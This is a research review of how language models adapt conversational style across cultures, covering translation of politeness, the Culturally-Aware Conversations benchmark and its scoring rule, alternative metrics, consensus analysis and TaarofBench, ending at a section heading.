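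A simpler prompt, which only asked GPT-4 to keep the politeness level and warned it that politeness varies across cultures, achieved part of this improvement, raising alignment to 0.60. The rest may not all come from the examples, because the full prompt also gave the original's style score and asked for a translation with the same score. Testing a prompt with the score but no examples would show how much each contributes. The examples also came from the scorers' training data, so the scorers could give higher scores to translations that resemble them.

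RASTA's advantage was less clear in human judgments than in the scorers' results. For each language paired with English, three bilingual speakers compared the RASTA translations of thirty messages with those from the simpler prompt and chose the version that better preserved the style of each message. By majority vote, RASTA won 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality. The politeness figure amounts to 18 or 19 messages out of thirty in each language, and random choices would produce 18 or more wins nearly one time in five. The judges also agreed little, with average correlations of 0.167 for politeness and 0.247 for formality. On this evidence, RASTA is probably an improvement, but smaller than the rise from 0.60 to 0.70 suggests.

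A weaker model can also copy content from the examples along with their style. Llama-3.2-11B improved from 0.52 to 0.63 on politeness, but its GEMBA score for translation quality fell from 90 to 85. For intimacy, its GEMBA score fell from 86 to 63. The researchers found that the model had often inserted information from the examples that was missing from the original message. This is a worse fault than GPT-4.5's unwanted confession because the added content comes from unrelated conversations.

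### Questions from eighteen countries

All of these studies assume that the cultures differ in the expected way. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) instead compares questions that users in eighteen countries posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public question site, with questions that six models wrote as if they came from each country. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are newer than any in the translation study.

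The models' questions varied less from country to country than people's did. On the researchers' measures of style, such as how ambiguous and how open-ended a question is, the standard deviation was 0.029 for models and 0.0785 for people. This looks like the same drift towards neutral style, in a task that didn't require the model to translate. Some of the difference is probably noise, however, because averages from small samples vary more. Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam each contributed fewer than sixty human questions, while each model wrote 160 per country.

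Borah and colleagues also checked the questions against Hall's contrast between high-context and low-context communication, using a program that counts words in psychological categories. They concluded that neither the people nor the models followed the expected pattern, in which Asian and Latin American countries are high-context and Western ones low-context. For the models, the evidence they describe fits this conclusion, since the United States came out as the most high-context country. For people, Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina scored highest, and Italy, Germany and France lowest. The researchers call this the opposite of what one would expect, but it is close to what Hall's scheme predicts.

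It would be hard to settle the matter with this method. A program that counts words cannot detect what high-context communication leaves unsaid. The people who posted were anonymous, so they had less reason to protect anyone's face. Before counting, the researchers also used Google Translate to put all the questions in other languages into English. Havaldar and colleagues had tested that service's output for style, with a best average of 0.58. The translation may have removed some of the indirectness in the Indonesian and Mexican questions.

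## A benchmark that asks which reply suits which country

An alternative to scoring a text's politeness is to show people several versions of a reply, ask which one suits their culture, and see whether a model picks the same one. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models. Havaldar also led the study of style in translation. The benchmark covers eight countries, and the researchers published it with three requirements for any test of how models converse across cultures.

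### Three requirements for a cultural test

Most earlier benchmarks test models on cultural facts. A typical question might be how many times a guest in Iran should refuse tea before accepting it. A model can answer correctly and still accept the tea at once when playing the guest.

The first requirement Havaldar and colleagues set, conversational framing, is that a test should place the model in a dialogue, because people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions about customs. Their second, stylistic sensitivity, is that a test should check whether the model changes its style to suit a culture while keeping the core content the same, a skill that a fact quiz can't detect.

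The last requirement, subjective correctness, is that a test should accept a range of plausible answers, because members of one culture disagree. A quiz with one right answer per country ignores this disagreement. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology. More than a third of the papers used nationality to decide who belongs to a culture, and 28% listed as a limitation that their proxy for culture was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

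Zhou and colleagues also found that 12% of the papers acknowledged treating culture as static. A benchmark based on one round of ratings does the same, and none of the three requirements addresses this.

### Building the conversations

Four professors of cultural psychology, behavioural science and communication helped to choose six situations in which they expected behaviour to differ most between cultures. Scores on the benchmark therefore describe the hard cases and not everyday conversation. For each situation, the researchers named the style axis along which they expected replies to vary. They published one sample conversation for each axis:

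| Style axis | Sample conversation | Who replies to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Directness to indirectness | The storm has damaged a shared roof | Neighbour to neighbour |
| Politeness to rudeness | A slide deck has too much text | Boss to employee |
| Insistence to yielding | There is apple pie to share | Grandparent to grandchild |
| Gratitude to expectation | Someone needs groceries | Friend to friend |
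| Pride to shame | A career setback taught resilience | Parent to child |
| Self-disclosure to secrecy | Work is causing stress | Husband to wife |

The researchers then paired each of the six situations with each of eight relationships, giving 48 combinations with one conversation each. Three of the relationships are in the family (husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild), two are at work (boss and employee, coworkers), and three are from daily life (friends, neighbours, strangers).

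OpenAI's model o3 wrote the conversations. For each combination it produced a short scenario, then an opening line for one character and five possible replies for the other, spread along the style axis. The researchers checked all 240 replies and made small changes to about thirty that sounded unnatural.

In the apple pie conversation, a grandparent in a park offers homemade pie to a child, who excitedly accepts a slice. The child opens with "Grandpa, that pie smells good!" These are the five replies:

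| Number | The grandparent's reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | "You must take a slice of it right now!" |
| 2 | "Then you should have a slice of it right here!" |
| 3 | "Would you perhaps enjoy a slice, dear?" |
| 4 | "If you wish, you can try a slice." |
| 5 | "You may have a slice if you'd like." |

Each rater read the scenario, the opening line and the replies, and chose the most appropriate reply for the culture they grew up in. A model gets the same material and the name of a country. The prompt describes the model as an expert in intercultural communication and limits its answer to a number from 1 to 5. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a band around the average choice of that country's raters.

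This item shows that a social ritual is hard to fit into two lines. Havaldar and colleagues included food offers because in some cultures a guest should refuse at first and accept later. Here the child wants the pie, so the grandparent has no refusal to overcome. Even if the child were reluctant, one reply could not show the grandparent repeating the offer until the child gives in. The item therefore measures how forcefully someone words a single offer, which is a small part of a custom like taarof.

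The steps between the replies are also uneven. Replies 4 and 5 are nearly the same. Only reply 3 contains "dear", so a rater might choose it for its warmth and appear to favour moderate insistence.

### What raters from eight countries chose

Twenty-four people rated the conversations, three each from the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. Eight were volunteers at the researchers' university, including all three Americans. The other sixteen came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Those recruits had to name the culture they knew best, and the researchers checked that it matched the nationality on their profile. The raters took 42 minutes on average, or less than a minute per conversation.

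Some of the raters' choices fit older research. The Dutch raters preferred direct replies, and the Japanese raters preferred very polite ones. In every kind of relationship, the Nigerians favoured insisting that others accept food and gifts. The Americans chose more self-disclosure than anyone else, and the gap was widest at work and in daily life.

The Indian ratings changed with the relationship. Indian raters tended to choose grateful replies at work, but within the family they chose replies that expected the other person to help. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that this reflects a strong sense of duty in Indian families. Elaborate thanks may be unnecessary for someone who is only doing their duty, and could even suggest that the help was optional. If this is right, a model that has learned a single way to be polite to Indians would sound stiff in family conversations. A single politeness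 score for India would hide this difference between work and family.

These patterns are all based on little data. The Indian pattern for gratitude at work comes from six choices, made by three raters on two conversations, and the one for gratitude in the family comes from nine choices. The Nigerian pattern comes from 24 choices, but only three people made them. Three other Nigerians might have chosen differently, especially since the country has hundreds of languages.

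The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the relationship from that of the favour, because each combination of situation and relationship has only one scenario. If the coworkers in the gratitude conversations happened to ask for a large favour and the relatives for a small one, that alone might have led the Indian raters to choose more gratitude at work. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the imposition *R* could differ along with distance and power. Several scenarios for each combination, with the same favours asked at home and at work, would help separate the two effects.

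Rank raises a similar problem, because in all three sample conversations between people of unequal rank, the senior person replies. A boss who criticises an employee's slides has much less need to be deferential than Sato. If the remaining conversations follow the same pattern, the benchmark barely tests how people address their superiors, which is where Japanese and American emails differ most.

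### Whether the replies keep the same content

The instructions told raters that the five replies "convey the same idea, but are stylistically different". The method depends on the replies conveying the same idea. If they also differ in content, a rater may choose one for that reason, and the researchers will record the choice as a preference for a style.

The groceries conversation comes close to the ideal. Its replies range from "I would really appreciate it" to "You need to", but in every version one friend wants the other to pick up groceries on the way home.

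The roof conversation does worse. According to the scenario, one neighbour tells the other that last night's storm damaged their shared roof. The other neighbour has asked whether anything looked odd, and the possible answers are:

| Number | The neighbour's reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Our shared roof was damaged by last night's storm." |
| 2 | "The storm wrecked our roof along the boundary last night." |
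| 3 | "It appears that last night's storm damaged our shared roof." |
| 4 | "It seems the storm may have affected our roof." |
| 5 | "I'm not certain, but I've heard our roof might be affected." |

Someone who hears reply 1 might call a roofer, while someone who hears reply 5 would probably go and look first. Reply 2 describes worse damage than reply 1. Reply 5 also presents the news as hearsay, although nothing in the scenario suggests the speaker heard it from someone else. A Dutch rater who chose reply 1 may have wanted to be direct, or just to tell the truth.

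One could defend the item by arguing that indirectness always works this way. The Japanese colleague who says "It is possible" also expresses doubt in words that literally mean something else, and the listener understands. In Pizziconi's example of the overexcited friend, the speaker pretends to be unsure. On this view, a reply's content is what the listener understands from it, so a neighbour used to hints would learn from reply 5 that the roof needs attention.

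This defence works for reply 4 but less well for reply 5. Pizziconi's speaker pretends to be unsure because the friend's mood is the friend's own business, whereas the roof belongs to both neighbours. The defence also makes the requirement harder to check, because whether two replies have the same content would then depend on the listener's culture, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

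The self-disclosure axis runs from telling to concealing, so moving along it necessarily changes what the listener learns. In the sample conversation, the husband's work stress is affecting his mood and he worries about the couple's future. At one end he tells his wife that he is "really scared about our future", and at the other that "there's nothing serious going on". This is a real cultural difference and a good one to study, but it concerns what people choose to reveal, not just how they word it.

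The slide deck conversation has a milder version of the problem. The politest replies only suggest improvements, while the rudest one orders the employee to revise the deck "right away". An employee who got a polite reply could reasonably leave the work until next week. Proud replies can add content too. In another published example, a student who failed an exam describes a better study routine, and only the proud version includes a prediction that he will pass every future exam.

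The researchers could have tested this by asking a second group of people what they concluded from each reply, such as whether the roof was definitely damaged. They would then have needed to rewrite replies that led to different conclusions, or score content separately.

### Why everything is in English

Japanese, Mexican and American raters all judged the same English sentences. Havaldar and colleagues call this a large limitation and give three reasons for using English. People from many cultures use chatbots in English, partly because models perform better in it. Getting o3 to write suitable conversations took many rounds of prompt changes, which the researchers could only do in English. They also could not have checked and edited the replies themselves in other languages.

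The first reason describes a real use, such as Sato writing to Karen. But English leaves out much of what this kind of test should measure. None of the five replies about the roof, for example, can show which verb ending a Japanese neighbour would choose. The Japanese raters could only pick the closest English sentence from a range set by o3. If even the politest option seemed a little curt, they had no way to show it.

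The recruits also had to read English well, so they are probably more familiar with the habits of English speakers than most people in Japan or Mexico are. This would tend to make the eight countries look more alike than they are.

Havaldar and colleagues kept the benchmark small so that people could check every item, unlike huge collections in which a model writes everything and people check only a sample. The low number of raters was less deliberate and depended on who was available on Prolific. They recommend a larger study that includes underrepresented cultures. They also acknowledge that nationality and language are imperfect proxies for culture and that biases in o3 may have carried over into the replies.

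### Choosing a number instead of writing

The benchmark moves towards conversational framing by giving the model a piece of dialogue, but the model chooses an answer from a list, as in the fact quizzes, rather than taking part in the dialogue. The prompt also names the country, which users often don't do.

Models are often much better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested open models on myths from ten cultures. On average, the models were right 67% of the time when they chose from ten options, but only 26% when they wrote their own answers. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) also found a large gap between the two formats in a test about the Igbo people of Nigeria, on which GPT-4o mini got 93.2% of the multiple-choice questions right.

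The size of such gaps depends partly on how plausible the wrong options are. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) makes a similar comparison for kinship terms. Its wrong options were broad terms rather than the most closely related ones, which makes choosing easier. Neighbouring replies in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* are hard to tell apart, so choosing the right one may be harder.

For values, the format can have the opposite effect. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) asked language models questions from two well-known frameworks for comparing national values, one of them Hofstede's. The models' answers matched the target cultures better without fixed options, and reordering the options changed the answers. It is therefore unclear whether a score on the benchmark overstates or understates how well a model would write.

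The order of the replies could distort the results. All six sample conversations list their replies in order along the axis, and the scoring treats the model's number as a position on that axis. If the test uses the same order, a model that habitually chooses the second option would appear to consistently prefer one style. Shuffling the replies and converting the answers back to positions on the axis would reveal this habit.

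The dialogues also differ from real use because they are between two people. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) separate norms for how people treat each other from norms for how an AI system should treat its user. They cite research showing that people relax some expectations with machines, such as returning favours, and suggest that people may expect more deference from an AI system than from a person. A Nigerian grandfather can insist that a child eat some pie, but a Nigerian user may not want a recipe assistant to be insistent.

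This matters less for a chatbot that drafts messages on someone's behalf, because Dan's email to Karen is a message between two people even if a chatbot writes it. The benchmark is better suited to judging such drafts than to judging how a chatbot should speak for itself.

### Later tests

Several newer tests address parts of these problems, but none meets all three requirements. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) uses several Arabic dialects instead of English, and its dialogues run longer than a single exchange, on the grounds that norms in real conversation emerge over several turns.

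*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in framing its test as a conversation. Tan, Zheng and colleagues class *Culturally-Aware Conversations* as a response-choice test that is only partly multi-turn and has no user asking an assistant for help. In their own test, a simulated user from one of ten East and Southeast Asian regions asks the model for practical help over several turns, in English or a local language. For example, a Malaysian Chinese father wants to arrange a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. The model has to work out the cultural constraints from what the user says. The users belong to 58 groups defined by features such as ethnicity and religion, so the test also captures some of the variation within countries.

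Tan and colleagues score replies on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a reply in an unsuitable tone could still do well. GPT-5 mini played the users and judged the replies, and it also ranked first among the eighteen models tested. The scores it gave were within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time, slightly more often than human raters were within one point of each other, but one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

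A range of acceptable answers for a whole country ignores which user is asking. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) instead defines subjective correctness for each user. It includes sixty simulated patients from six cultures, each of whom follows some of their culture's norms and avoids others. The model sees earlier conversations that reveal these preferences indirectly, then answers a health question. A checklist drawn from that patient's preferences determines whether the answer is suitable.

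GPT-5.2 met 51.7% of the checklist items for norms that a patient avoided, but only 6.5% for norms that a patient followed. It met 47.3% and 3.5%, respectively, without the earlier conversations, so most of its success with the first group came from giving the advice it would have given anyone. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that models sometimes adapted more readily to a patient's way of talking than to practices the patient had stated, though this varied by culture. The model that checked the answers agreed with each of two human annotators less than two-thirds of the time, so small differences in these scores mean little.

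A benchmark can also describe how models answer instead of scoring whether they answer correctly. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit communities that they linked to seven countries, and had three open models answer them freely. Language models, including one of the three that had written the answers, then labelled how each answer was framed, for instance whether it was written from the viewpoint of a community member or an outsider, and whether it generalised about a group. This method needs no list of options and nobody to decide which answer is right. It can show that one model writes as an insider more often than another, but without ratings from people in those countries it cannot show which they would prefer.

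## Deciding what counts as correct when raters disagree

Suppose three raters from one country each choose a different reply in the apple pie conversation. One wants the grandfather to insist, another prefers the middle option, a gentle question, and the third would let the child decide. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong still needs a rule for which replies to accept. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* uses a formula that has a large effect on the scores.

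### The accepted range

From the raters' choices, Havaldar and colleagues calculate an accepted range, the band of style values that counts as right for a country:

accepted range = *μ* ± 0.674*σ*

Here *μ* is the mean of the choices and *σ* is their standard deviation. The researchers then round both ends of the range to whole numbers. In their example, 1.25 to 2.67 becomes 1 to 3, so they accept replies 1, 2 and 3.

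The range uses 0.674 because half of all values in a normal distribution (a bell curve) lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean. It is therefore meant to cover the middle half of the answers a whole country would give. The range widens when people disagree, which puts subjective correctness into practice. But three answers give only a very rough idea of how much people in a country disagree, and choices among five replies need not follow a bell curve.

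### What the models scored

Havaldar and colleagues tested five models, all released in 2024 or 2025. These are the percentages of the 48 conversations in which each model chose an accepted reply:

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 56 | 71 | 63 | 60 | 71 | 64.2 |
| Netherlands | 65 | 56 | 73 | 56 | 69 | 63.8 |
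| Nigeria | 58 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 58.8 |
| China | 56 | 54 | 56 | 48 | 65 | 55.8 |
| Mexico | 52 | 58 | 67 | 46 | 56 | 55.8 |
| Japan | 50 | 60 | 58 | 46 | 46 | 52.1 |
| Korea | 52 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 56 | 52.1 |
| India | 48 | 54 | 44 | 54 | 46 | 49.2 |

The published averages for China (55.43%) and Korea (52.88%) are slightly off, so the table gives averages recalculated from the five models' scores. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models perform best on Western norms, since America and the Netherlands rank highest.

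With only 48 conversations, one model's score for one country has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Each country's average combines five models, but all five answered the same conversations and probably found the same ones hard. The margin for an average is therefore between 6 points, if the models' errors were unrelated, and 14 points, if they were identical. For the difference between two countries, the margin is between 9 and 20 points, so the 15-point gap between America and India may be due to chance.

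### Why disagreement makes a country easier

Working the rule through for a few sets of choices reveals a bigger problem. The last column gives the score a model would expect if it picked one of the five replies at random:

| Raters' choices | Range before rounding | Accepted replies | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2, 3 | 40% |
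| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.65 to 4.35 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.78 to 3.89 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |

(These ranges use the sample standard deviation. The population version, which gives slightly narrower ranges, accepts the same replies in all five cases.)

If any reply chosen by a rater counts as correct, a conversation becomes easier for the model as the raters disagree more. With five replies to choose from, a model that guesses at random is right one time in five when all the raters choose reply 2, but three times in five when they split between replies 1, 2 and 3.

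In the apple pie conversation, the raters chose replies 1, 3 and 5. The rule rejects two of these three answers and accepts replies 2 and 4, which nobody chose. If a country is divided between families that insist and families that leave the child alone, the average describes a mild insistence that neither kind of family practises.

In the last row, two people choose the same reply, a third picks the one at the opposite end by mistake, and the rule accepts four replies out of five. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), in which people rated how appropriate models' answers were in Arabic, examined the fifty answers with the most disagreement. One had ratings of 1, 1 and 5, which the researchers attributed to error because a rating did not match the rater's written reason. They found only a few such errors among the fifty, so most of the disagreement was probably real. The raters of *Culturally-Aware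 Conversations* did not have to give written reasons, so it is hard to tell their errors from real disagreement.

Havaldar and colleagues do not report what a guessing model would score in each country, but other researchers can calculate it from the released data. In an extreme case, where three raters chose completely at random, all 125 possible sets of choices would be equally likely, and a guessing model would average about 55% across them. This is higher than the models' average for Japan, Korea or India. A model that always chose reply 3 would score 82%.

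Real raters surely agree more than that, so the true baselines are lower. But the middle reply's advantage still matters, because models already tend towards a neutral style when they translate, and a rule that often accepts the middle reply would reward the same tendency here.

### Are models really better at Western norms?

If American raters disagreed more than Indian ones, models would score higher on America without understanding it any better. A common way to allow for this is to subtract the guessing baseline and divide by the room that is left above it:

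corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose the accepted ranges contained an average of 2.5 replies for America and 1.5 for India, giving baselines of 50% and 30%. America's 64.2% would become a corrected score of 28%, and India's 49.2% would become 27%, so the 15-point gap would shrink to about one point. These baselines are invented, and the real ones could widen or narrow the gap. The three American raters, all from one university, may have agreed more than most Americans would. If so, the American ranges are unusually narrow, and the models' lead on America is larger than it looks.

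The individual scores also aren't consistently higher for Western countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on Nigeria than on America, GPT-5 mini did better on Mexico than on America, and GPT-4.1 did better on Japan than on the Netherlands. A Western advantage is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

A model can also score well without adapting to anyone. Suppose the accepted range for one conversation is 1 to 3 for the Netherlands and 2 to 4 for Japan. A model that answers 2 for both countries is right both times, although it has treated Dutch and Japanese preferences as the same. To test stylistic sensitivity, as intended, the benchmark would have to compare a model's answers across countries and check whether they move in the same direction as the raters' choices. Models may well do poorly on that comparison. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent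 cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with survey answers about fifteen behaviours, each in ten situations, and found that the models underestimated how much societies differ.

### Scoring against the answers people gave

One alternative is to keep all the raters' answers and test how closely the model reproduces their distribution. The model answers the same question many times, and the researcher compares the distribution of its answers with that of the raters' answers. The Wasserstein distance is a suitable measure for ordered scales, such as 1 to 5. It is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so a lower value means a closer match.

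A second alternative is to score the model against a held-out rater. The researcher hides one rater's choice, checks whether the model's answer matches it, and repeats this for every rater. The same three sets of choices give quite different results under the three methods. In each cell, the first figure is for a model that always chooses reply 3 and the second for a model that guesses:

| Raters' choices | Accepted range | Wasserstein distance | Match with a held-out rater |
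|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0% / 20% | 1.0 / 1.4 | 0% / 20% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 100% / 60% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 33% / 20% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 100% / 60% | 1.3 / 0.4 | 33% / 20% |

When the raters choose 1, 3 and 5, a model that always chooses the middle no longer gets full marks on the distance measure. But the guessing model now does very well, because its answers are nearly as scattered as the raters'. Scoring models on how well they match the distribution therefore needs a baseline as much as scoring them against the accepted range does.

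*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which teams built systems to predict how people would judge sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. The systems were tested on predicting both the distribution of raters' answers and the answers of individual raters. They were compared with two baselines, one that answered at random and one that always gave the most frequent answer or distribution. On sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, the best system was 0.75 steps from the raters' distribution, compared with 1.17 for the most-frequent baseline and 1.54 for random answers. On irony, only one team predicted individual raters significantly better than the most-frequent baseline. Without that baseline, several other systems would have seemed to have learned something about the raters.

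Three raters are also too few to show a country's distribution. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), models learned from sentence pairs that a hundred people had labelled. Labels from about ten people per pair were enough to get most of the possible improvement in matching the distribution, but learning which pairs people disagreed about took labels from twenty to fifty. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks, and choosing among five replies may well require more people than choosing among the three labels in this study.

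Three raters can all agree even when their country is almost evenly split. If 60% of people prefer reply 2 and 40% prefer reply 4, three random raters would all agree 28% of the time. The benchmark would then accept only one reply, and in about a quarter of these cases it would be the one the minority prefers.

When a model is scored on matching a held-out rater, random guessing always scores 20%, however much the raters disagree. This gives scores from different countries the same baseline, which the other methods don't. An answer that nobody gave scores zero. But the best possible score varies between countries. In the country where raters split 60–40, a model that always gave the more common answer would match 60% of people, and no model could do better without knowing something about the individual. Two random people from that country would match each other only 52% of the time. Reporting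 that figure beside the model's score would show whether the model predicts people in a country about as well as they predict each other.

Exact matching gives no credit for near misses, even though some neighbouring replies in the benchmark differ very little. Counting the steps between answers would give partial credit, but it would again reward models for choosing a safe middle reply. If three raters choose replies 1, 3 and 5, reply 3 is on average 1.3 steps from a rater's choice, while the raters' choices are on average 2.7 steps from each other.

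Of these methods, exact matching probably makes the best use of the existing ratings. Each country has 144 individual choices, which is enough to compare models with people roughly but not precisely.

### Testing whether there is a norm at all

Scoring a model against a country's raters makes little sense if the raters share no norm. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, devised a way to test whether people share one. They wrote for anthropologists, who often ask people about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves. Their method, cultural consensus analysis, assumes that people who know a subject agree with each other about it. Tennis players, for example, give more similar answers to questions about tennis than people who have never played.

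The method assumes that every question has one answer that is right for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Person *i* knows the answer to a share *D*ᵢ of the questions and guesses the rest. Romney and colleagues call *D*ᵢ the person's cultural competence, which here means only how much of the group's shared knowledge the person has. If each question has *L* options, two people give the same answer with probability

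*P*(match) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The first term covers questions that both people know, and the second covers lucky matches. A researcher can observe the share of questions on which two people match, *M*, and solve for the product of their competences:

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

Suppose that raters A and B choose the same reply in 28 of the 48 conversations, A and C in 25, and B and C in 21. With five replies to choose from, the product of the two raters' competences is about 0.48 for A and B, 0.40 for A and C, and 0.30 for B and C. The only positive competences that fit are about 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. The researcher can then estimate the right reply in each conversation by giving more weight to A's choice than to C's.

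Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students who took a 40-question true-or-false quiz on general knowledge. The competences they calculated from the matches alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on the students' real scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question except one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong.

The test for a shared norm uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes behind many correlations. If the group shares one set of answers, a single factor should explain most of the agreement, and everyone should be positively related to it. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the next only 8%, so they clearly shared a view. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed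 hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people were negatively related to the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

Agreement about conversational style could also vary by situation. Nigerians might agree on how firmly to offer food but have no common view on how to report a damaged roof. If so, a model's answer about the roof should not count for or against it. Scoring by the accepted range treats both cases alike, which makes the roof conversation easy to pass.

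Three raters per country are also too few for this test. They form only three pairs, which is just enough to estimate each rater's competence but not to check whether one factor fits. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 could settle 95% of true-or-false questions with high confidence. Groups with lower average competence need more people.

Even with a larger group, the method calls for caution. Romney and colleagues intended it for shared beliefs and warned against using it for personal preferences. Each of the six style axes may need a separate analysis, because someone typical of their country in how they give thanks may be unusual in how much they disclose. That would leave only eight conversations per axis. Also, once the test has found a norm, the method returns one right answer, while the aim is to accept several.

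Consensus analysis can separate cases that a simple accuracy score would not. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied it to ten models and to people from ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey. On both corruption and science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their consensus answer matched the human one for at least 80% of the corruption questions, but for fewer than half of the science and technology questions. On happiness, the models agreed with each other less than people did, especially in the five countries with less ethnic diversity.

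Pothugunta and Lalor built each country's group of models from ten models with six prompts each, so their measure of agreement shows how similar the models are to one another, not how much variety any one model would produce if asked to imitate a population.

### Noise in the models' answers

The raters are only one source of uncertainty, because models also change their answers when a researcher repeats or rewords the question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions about values to twelve models, repeating them with different random seeds and in thirty versions of the prompt. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

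noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

The noise was larger than the typical difference between models in 49 of the 117 cases where the ratio of the two could be calculated. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model across a map of cultural values by about the distance between some countries. The general lean towards Western values held up, because all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the half of the map that the researchers associate with those values.

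The ratio can exaggerate the problem. If the models' true positions are all similar, the spread between them is small and the ratio is high even when each model is fairly consistent. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise also gives a higher total than the usual way of combining independent errors. Still, Havaldar and colleagues describe only one wording of their prompt, at each model's default settings, so it is unclear how many of their models' answers would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

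*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) questions another assumption, that a model which matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. A country's average on the benchmark covers six style axes, so it could hide that a model is good at Japanese politeness but poor at Japanese gratitude.

### Differences between people in one country

A larger panel would give more reliable country averages, but those averages may not predict much about any one person. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) found that, for the median of thirty personality traits, only 3.3% of the variation was between countries. Conversational style probably varies more by country than personality does, since people learn greetings and forms of address from those around them. But someone's nationality may still be a poor guide to how much directness they like.

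Models seem to predict country averages much better than individual attitudes. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), models answered a European social survey in the role of individual respondents from thirty countries. Within a typical country, the correlation between the models' answers and the real respondents' answers was at most 0.028. In repeated runs, 95% of the variation a model produced within a country was random. A model could therefore reproduce the spread of opinion in a country fairly well without being able to predict who holds which opinion, and a test that compares distributions would not detect this.

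A person's earlier ratings may help a model predict their judgments more than their background does. In the competition described by Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team greatly improved its model's predictions by giving it previous ratings by the same person, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which trained a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity did help.

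## Tests in which the model writes its own reply

A model that picks the right reply from five options may write a quite different one when it has no options to choose from. Researchers can test this by letting the model answer freely, but a person or a program must then judge whether each answer suits the culture. The most detailed test of this kind covers taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which a warm "thank you" can be the wrong reply.

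### The taxi driver's offer

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios on twelve topics, including payment, invitations, gifts, compliments and requests. The paper uses the example of a taxi driver in Iran, who may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying.

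Each scenario has six parts, as in this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | An office in Iran |
| Model's role | Employee |
| User's role | Boss |
| Context | The boss gets up to pour some coffee |
| User's line | "Do you want some coffee?" |
| Expected behaviour | Decline at first, out of politeness, before accepting |

The prompt contains everything except the last row, plus an instruction to write only the next turn in the conversation. The model therefore has to produce the refusal itself.

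Sadr and colleagues collected thirty types of taarof from academic and cultural sources and used them to write 150 scenarios by hand. GPT-4 then produced two variants of each by changing details such as the roles and the place, and five native Persian speakers reviewed all the scenarios. Taarof is expected in about 70% of them. It would be out of place in the other 30%, so a model that refused everything would fail those. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, and it would seem disrespectful to decline.

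GPT-4 also served as the judge. It read the scenario, the reply and the expected behaviour, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the reply met the expectation. This is easier than judging taarof from scratch, because the judge is told what behaviour to look for. In a check of only fifty replies, the judge agreed with human labels 94% of the time, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

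### How models and people scored

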